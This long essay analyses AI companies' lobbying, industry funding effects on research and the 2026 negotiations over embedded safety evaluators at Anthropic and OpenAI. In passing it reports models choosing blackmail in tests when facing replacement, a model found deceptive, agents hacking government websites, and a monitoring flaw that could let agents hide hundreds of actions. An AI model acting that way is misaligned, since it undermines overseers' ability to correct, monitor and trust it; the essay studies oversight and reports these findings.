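Critics still found the plan too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a new model is, so tests might let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They called this a possible form of regulatory capture, though one that would give companies permission to continue rather than an advantage over smaller rivals.

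Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked the essay but didn't believe Anthropic would act on it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes his complaint that the only federal bill the company had used its influence to support was its own October draft, which did none of the things the essay describes. His count leaves out the state laws, but he is right to give more weight to the lobbying than to the essay, because a company gives up nothing by proposing a waiting period unless a legislature might pass one.

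OpenAI's plan depends on companies agreeing to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence. Altman and Brockman want developers to raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

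They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word an average probability (a geometric mean) of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and if that improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. OpenAI calculates its scores on its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

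Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan gives governments no specific role. The plan also doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to verify compliance or explain what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. The weak-rules explanation predicts these gaps. The plan would make a poor barrier to entry, because a private agreement can't bind a company that refuses to join, but it might still reduce competition among those that did.

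Proposing a voluntary limit is also consistent with sincere concern. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it, and an honest executive might propose a voluntary limit because it could start sooner than a law. But OpenAI also wanted voluntary arrangements in early 2025, when it was asking the government to override state safety rules.

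### Where the companies differ

Meta's record is the easiest to explain. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the EU's code and funded committees to influence state politics, which all fit a preference for weak rules. It may also have been protecting its open-weight models, and it has done little to suggest it wants strict rules of any kind.

OpenAI asked for licences in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, sought federal preemption of state laws and a voluntary partnership in 2025, and had moved towards supporting mandatory audits by mid-2026. Apart from the request for licences, hardly any of this looks like an attempt to shut out competitors. OpenAI has usually wanted fewer binding duties than legislators were proposing, although its recent requests are stricter than its earlier ones.

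Anthropic is harder to classify. It has supported more binding rules than OpenAI or Meta, and it gave $40 million to a group that wants stricter ones. But it also helped to weaken SB 1047, criticised the RAISE Act before Hochul softened it, and privately offered Congress a bill well short of its public proposals. This record fits a company that sincerely wants regulation but also wants to keep regulators from interfering much with its own work. It could also fit one that supports mild laws because it expects worse ones otherwise.

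Bullock has suggested that somebody write the strong federal bill that Amodei's November essay describes, so that Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

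## Whether funding and access change research findings

Officials who write AI rules rely on research as well as lobbyists, and companies pay for much of that research or control the access it needs. This could create a funding effect, in which sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than unsponsored ones do. No study seems to have compared the findings of company-funded and independent research on AI safety. But medical researchers have measured the funding effect in drug trials since the 1990s, and economists have run an experiment on a similar problem with pollution auditors.

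### Drug trials

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence. The review includes 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

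| Outcome | How often in sponsored studies, relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

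A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The effect is moderate, but it could easily change which drug a doctor prescribes. The result for harms, which rests on four papers, is much less certain. Sponsorship might have made favourable results either rarer or far more common. This limits how well the review applies to AI safety research, which is mostly about harms.

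Ordinary quality checks did not detect the bias. Reviewers of medical evidence check whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignment, kept track of patients who dropped out and reported every outcome they had planned to. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on all of these, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A trial can pass all these checks and still be biased, for example if it compares a company's new drug with too low a dose of the old one.

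Part of the effect may arise because companies pay for trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success. They would then get more favourable results than other sponsors without misleading anyone. Lundh and colleagues could only compare existing studies, so they couldn't rule this out.

The size of the effect also varies. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which the odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer paid for the study. *The Influence of Industry Affiliation on Randomized Controlled Trials of Platelet-Rich Plasma* found no link between industry ties and conclusions in trials of this injection for arthritic knees. Most of those trials favoured the injection or found it no worse than the alternatives,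 so a funding effect would have been hard to detect.

Odds ratios can make the effect of funding look bigger than it is. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) reports an odds ratio of 2.9 for results favouring the sponsor, comparing trials that industry funded alone with trials that it funded with others. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second, a ratio of only 1.15.

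Joe Bak-Coleman, who studies industry influence on science, cites the Cochrane review in a critique of the organisations that evaluate AI models, many of which take money from charities whose donors have invested in AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. That is a fair question about public trust, but the Cochrane review measured the effect of manufacturers sponsoring studies of their own products. A shareholder's gift made through a charity may have a weaker effect, or none.

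### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Better causal evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report.

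The safeguards didn't work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory among them, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories over two years. They made four changes:

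- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of the work.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, engineers also checked some of these factories. For fine particles in smoke, 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 7 per cent of the auditors'. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

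The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Factories under it also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one. This suggests that the old arrangement had made auditors dishonest, and that the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting better auditors for the trial.

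Duflo and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from each change. They think the changes depended on one another. For example, higher pay would achieve little if a factory could still bribe an auditor whom nobody checked. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

The trial is most relevant to AI where a company chooses and pays its own evaluator, which Anthropic's draft bill would have allowed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives a similar warning from finance, where Enron's auditor earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. The paper proposes that AI companies pay evaluators through a common fund.

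Gujarat had two advantages that AI regulators mostly lack. Its regulator already punished polluters and had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the trial. The engineers could also repeat a reading within a couple of weeks and compare the numbers. A second evaluator can rerun a test of whether a model will help make a weapon, but checking a judgement that a model is hiding its aims is much harder.

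Nor did the trial test the effect of depending on a company for access, which is Alfour's complaint about evaluators such as METR.

### The questions that researchers ask

According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), sponsors can influence which questions researchers ask, how they design studies, which results they publish and how they describe them.

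Tobacco companies influenced research mostly by choosing which questions were studied. In 1954 they set up a committee to fund research, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it had given out more than $130 million, which led to nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects. They turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and looked for ones that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. A study of pet birds could be sound, but the council still did damage by not funding other studies.

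Abdalla and Abdalla think technology companies' money could affect AI research in a similar way. They looked up computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Among those who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could determine, 58 per cent (19 of 33) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Including past jobs and support during their studies raised the figure to 97 per cent.

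These numbers show that the ties are common, but not that the companies single out ethicists, since the same method found that 58 per cent of all AI professors had received such money. The paper also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with financial ties to the companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* later reported this as 59 per cent of papers on the subject in "top AI journals", which suggests a survey of the field rather than a sample of 17 commentaries.

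Abdalla and Abdalla admit that the tobacco comparison is imperfect. They don't claim that technology companies mean to distort research, because historians know the tobacco companies' intentions only from documents that came out in court. They also accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. A more important difference for AI safety is that frontier AI companies fund research into whether their own products could cause a catastrophe, as if the tobacco companies had paid for studies of smoking and lung cancer.

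Social media is probably a closer comparison, since technology companies control the data as well as much of the funding (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*). *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 per cent, at least one author had recently been funded by, collaborated with or worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20 per cent of the papers revealed such a tie to readers. Of the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had one of these ties.

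The ties were more common than average in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. We would expect this if companies preferred studies that put the responsibility on users. But the definition of a tie is broad, since having recently written a paper with a Microsoft employee counts even if the new study is about Facebook. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also can't tell whether companies changed what researchers studied or supported people who were already interested in misinformation, and they compared the topics of studies rather than their findings.

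Studies of AI research have the same limitation. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots, but took no position on whether this was harmful. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* covers about 49,800 conference papers up to 2022. Twelve per cent of industry-funded papers from the last five years were highly cited, compared with 2 per cent of those with no declared funding. The difference might reflect better work, more computing power or a famous name, and it isn't evidence that the papers reached conclusions the companies liked.

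### Tests, scores and wording

A small comparison of findings exists for medical AI. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled studies of software that looks for broken bones in X-rays and similar images. In the four studies with industry funding, the software caught 94 per cent of fractures, compared with 89 per cent in the 11 others. But it correctly cleared only 86 per cent of patients without a fracture, compared with 90 per cent. The confidence intervals overlap, and the two differences nearly cancel out. The software in the funded studies may have been set to flag more images. With so few studies, the comparison could easily have missed a funding effect as large as the one in drug trials.

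Most evidence about general-purpose AI concerns tests of ability. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, it advertised the model's score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paid to have the test created, that it and the test's developer had kept this secret until the announcement, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the questions. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, though this does not show that the score was wrong.

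Meta's Llama 4 is a worse case. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) also found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before the release. Chatbot Arena let a few companies do this and publish only the scores they chose.

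Even honestly measured scores become misleading under such a rule. If all 27 versions had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the best one would typically have scored about two standard deviations too high. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the best version's lead would be genuine. Singh and colleagues have an interest here too, as several of them work at Cohere, which develops competing models. Their complaint about Meta is company research that is unfavourable to a company, though not to Cohere.

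A company that wants its model to look safe could use the same methods, such as trying many versions of a safety test. It could also test with weak prompts that fail to bring out a dangerous ability. A reader would not detect this by checking the statistics.

The wording of conclusions is easier to check, because readers can compare it with the results. Results and conclusions agreed less often in the sponsored drug studies than in the unsponsored ones. The best-known case in AI is Google, which told researchers to "strike a positive tone" and to consult the policy and public relations teams about papers on certain topics, according to leaked documents reported by Abdalla and Abdalla. They worry that grants to university researchers may go through similar approval, but they have no evidence of this.

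### Results that companies hold back

The most serious accusations concern work that companies didn't publish. In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on how AI might harm the economy. Two members of its economic research team left partly for this reason, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope.

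Staff who left OpenAI earlier had made similar complaints. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Miles Brundage, who had led policy research there, said when he left in October 2024 that he could no longer easily publish on every subject he cared about. Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of human-level AI. Fortune also noted that Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, over a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

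Researchers at Google DeepMind need several approvals before they publish, and some papers wait six months. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that three former scientists told the *Financial Times* the company was reluctant to release work that would help competitors or show weaknesses in its Gemini model. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that it held back research on flaws in OpenAI's models, so looking better than its rivals can't have been its only motive.

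Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing a safety report on it. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the report was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't appeared a week later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its safety promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The delay is documented, whereas the stories about unpublished research rely largely on former or anonymous employees. Nobody outside the companies can read that research to judge whether it was suppressed or was simply weak.

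Withholding papers could greatly skew the published evidence. Suppose half of a company's studies have alarming results, and it publishes 90 per cent of the reassuring studies but only 30 per cent of the alarming ones. Only a quarter of its published studies will then be alarming.

### Results that companies publish against themselves

Frontier AI companies do publish unflattering findings about their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs, even when the replacement shared its values. A month later Anthropic published a comparison that a drug company would seldom publish, because its own product tied for the worst result. In this related test of 16 models from several companies, Claude Opus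 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

OpenAI disclosed in its report on o3 that the model gave false answers to a third of the questions in a test about people, about twice the rate of its predecessor. The company also disclosed that GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it cancelled, was deceptive.

Some of these findings may not have hurt the companies. A tobacco company could only lose from evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. Evidence that an AI model will blackmail people may put off some customers, but it also makes the model seem powerful and its developer seem candid, and it supports the laws that Anthropic asks for. Sacks would count it as part of the fear-mongering. A funding effect in AI safety could therefore push findings towards alarm or reassurance, depending on the company and the risk.

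False answers are different, because they make a product less useful without making it seem more powerful. OpenAI's admission about o3 is therefore better evidence of honesty than Anthropic's blackmail tests, although the tests were more dramatic. Most of the findings that former employees say companies held back were also commercially awkward, such as job losses and weaker performance than a rival's model. Kokotajlo's complaint is an exception, since it concerned the kind of extreme risk that AI companies are said to like discussing.

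These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to be more careful with a company's research on jobs, or on how its model compares with rivals, than with its report that the model misbehaved in a test. If OpenAI publishes little about job losses, that is poor evidence that AI isn't causing them.

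## The 2026 dispute over outside evaluators

Outsiders could look for the results that AI companies don't disclose, but only if the companies give them access. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to its employees', and OpenAI promised the same. The companies and evaluators then spent weeks negotiating over what the evaluators could see and publish. Meanwhile, critics argued that the best-known evaluator, METR, was too close to Anthropic to do the job.

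Beth Barnes, the founder of the small nonprofit METR, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years as a researcher, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests of AI models. She also considered herself one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. In its early work with the companies, her group tried out GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements. METR later wrote that nobody should call this an audit, since it had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

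### Anthropic hires Accenture

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. He named METR as a suitable evaluator and compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks. Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day.

Six days later Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, rather than METR. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay for the evaluations itself, although it wrote that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", neither of which existed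 yet.

Accenture also had other business with Anthropic. It was already the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* adds that the two firms had a separate partnership to promote AI to businesses. A damaging report on Claude could make it harder for Accenture to sell Claude to its clients, a conflict that the firms' press releases about the evaluations didn't address. Enron's auditor had a similar conflict because it had consulting fees to lose. Anthropic was right about pooled funding, which resembles part of what worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat, but it would only change who paid for the evaluations. Accenture would still have its other business with Anthropic to protect.

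### Negotiations and dismissals

Amodei had written that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But according to two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters, both companies were privately asking for strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

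Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

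Neither reply is a complete denial, and Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve newcomers' reports. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they matter more for AI safety because an evaluator may need the information a company most wants to hide, such as how it trained a model, to explain why the model is dangerous.

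While the evaluators were negotiating, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI accused them of breaking its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

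Both accounts of the dismissals could be true. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three researchers had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. If one of them shared something with METR without permission, that person would have both breached confidentiality and communicated with an evaluator. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had told them they could share. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees have probably become more careful about what they tell evaluators.

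### METR moves into Anthropic

On 14 October METR proposed that AI companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

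Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can make METR remove information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. Anthropic therefore risks a public complaint if it cuts a passage merely because it is embarrassing. These terms are much better for METR than those Reuters had described earlier that week. The Reuters story can't have caused all the improvement, since one of its sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already changed by 8 October.

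METR accepted some restrictions in return. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of the six embedded evaluators. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the six can't ask most of their colleagues for a second opinion.

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what Anthropic thinks evaluators need, including freedom to publish and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Most of Anthropic's evaluators did not yet meet this standard. SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needed the company's approval to publish. Anthropic was also paying Accenture. The firm is large enough to survive without the money, but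 the staff who do the evaluations might lose their jobs.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. It gave a specific assignment to each of four organisations: METR and Transluce, both nonprofits; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish |
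|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly everything Anthropic's risk teams can see | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can criticise |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Evidence on whether models secretly work against OpenAI | Two reports, without confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Its findings, without confidential information |
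| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assignment lasts six weeks.

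OpenAI's terms fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

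Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can suggest people to approve, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone without approval contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence, and few would want to try so soon after the dismissals.

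Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is reasonable in that an employee may be wrong, but it gives OpenAI a say in whether some of the most useful evidence becomes public. The main protection is that Apollo can reveal when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information or ask for redactions merely because a finding makes the company look bad.

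Thezvi points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour than the one it got. Balesni recalled that none of his colleagues had a good answer when he asked, in his last week at OpenAI, why evaluators were haggling over small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised them employee-like access.

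Thezvi still gives OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily. That may be too generous, because the company was under heavy pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control".

### The case against METR

Generous access is of little use if the evaluator doesn't want to find problems. Sacks had questioned METR's independence the day after Amodei's essay, and Gyges (2026) soon made a fuller case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges compares METR with financial auditors, who generally can't check the accounts of people they have lived with or dated. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It also works at Constellation, a shared research centre where some company staff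 have desks. These ties are not in dispute, but outsiders can't tell how many of METR's judgements they might affect.

Gyges also argues that METR is too small and has no real power. METR had told reporters that it employed about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR can hire more, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't tell its government supervisor to leave. This objection would also apply to an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic.

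In the accusation that spread most widely, Bass argued that METR depends on more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He wrote that if the shares fell, METR's funders would suffer, so METR can't risk harming Anthropic. The argument depends on several claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

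Moskovitz has confirmed that his foundation, Good Ventures, holds Anthropic shares and says he gets no personal benefit from them. Their value is less certain. Protos reports that *Forbes* put the donated stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May. By that estimate the shares were worth at most $7.7 billion, but Bass presents this figure as the minimum. Bass also claims that the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Its latest available tax filing doesn't confirm this, since it shows $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't list Anthropic by name. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that works closely with Good Ventures, said the shares hadn't gone to his organisation.

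The connection to METR is weaker still. METR thanks more than a dozen supporters on its website, including the Packard Foundation, Pew, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. It names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though the list isn't complete. Coefficient Giving did fund the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges also says METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. He suspects everyone knew the money would end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it.

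Another donor links METR more clearly to an Anthropic investor, Jaan Tallinn. METR lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes his money.

Even if Bass is right about where the money comes from, METR wouldn't need Anthropic's share price to stay high in order to survive. If Anthropic lost nine-tenths of its value, the $7.7 billion stake would still be worth about $770 million, more than ten times the $71 million METR raised. A more realistic worry is that donors who admire Anthropic would stop supporting an evaluator that criticised it harshly. None of the critics has shown that a donor tried to influence METR in this way.

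Gyges thinks the free use of AI models that METR gets from companies is worth millions of dollars. METR has acknowledged that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It could perhaps use its new donations to pay for the use of models, but it would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased ones.

Bak-Coleman looked beyond METR and mapped the connections between AI companies, their investors, effective altruist charities and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation and research organisations. The map shows many connections. For example, a METR board member used to be a founding adviser at Transluce, and the head of another member organisation, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman's concern is whether the public can trust such a network, whatever the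 intentions of the people in it. But any young field with a few dozen organisations would have many connections, and the map doesn't show how a particular connection influences someone's judgment.

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team for METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed risks from AI agents used inside OpenAI and three other companies. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the report's checklist of conflicts of interest didn't mention Cunningham's previous job at OpenAI. It should have, but given his reported reasons for leaving, any bias may well have made him harder on OpenAI.

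A more serious case involves METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR doesn't seem to have hidden this. Still, an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a company has a much more direct interest in pleasing it than one whose employer has a donor whose foundation owns shares in the company. METR could have given the work to somebody else, unless nobody else had the skills.

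Goodfire has ties to both leading companies. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire is said to have turned down the offer. It is hard to guess which company these ties would lead Goodfire to favour.

METR replies that it has never accepted payment from AI companies and controls its own research methods. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. This rule is costly because Anthropic's staff plan to give away billions. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest. Its critics learned much of what they know about its friendships, offices and free computing from these disclosures, so METR looks worse than an evaluator that doesn't disclose the same things.

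### What METR and Transluce have published

METR has embarrassed both Anthropic and OpenAI, which an evaluator under their influence would presumably avoid doing. In March 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In the summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to do the same at OpenAI. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

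CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't reveal where it had done so.

Transluce had meanwhile revealed that OpenAI's agents hacked government websites. OpenAI still chose both Transluce and METR as assessors in November, which is some evidence against Alfour's fear that companies shut out evaluators who criticise them. But OpenAI kept their assignments narrow, and it may have thought that dropping well-known critics would look worse than keeping them.

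METR's overall conclusions have been less critical than its individual findings. In October 2025 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR mainly objected that Opus 4 might be reasoning towards bad goals without Anthropic's tests revealing it. But it agreed that the risk was low and that Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. thezvi described a later review as also questioning Anthropic's methods while accepting that the risk was low.

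Part of the explanation may be that companies correct their reports before METR publishes its reviews. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contained 6 significant and 17 minor criticisms, compared with 3 and 9 in the published version. The review attributes some of the change to Anthropic fixing problems that METR had raised. Readers of the final version alone can't tell whether METR also softened any criticisms. In May 2026, METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of another Anthropic report and listed the differences. Doing this for other reviews would help readers tell whether criticisms had been softened.

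Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published its finding that the company was improving its models much faster than before. Safety campaigners found this alarming, but investors may have been pleased, so the timing doesn't clearly show that METR was willing to risk hurting the share price. METR's reporting of flaws in the monitoring systems is better evidence of its independence, because no company gains much from news that its safeguards don't work.

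The best evidence that dependence has affected METR's work comes from its joint investigation with Redwood of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. METR and Redwood said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

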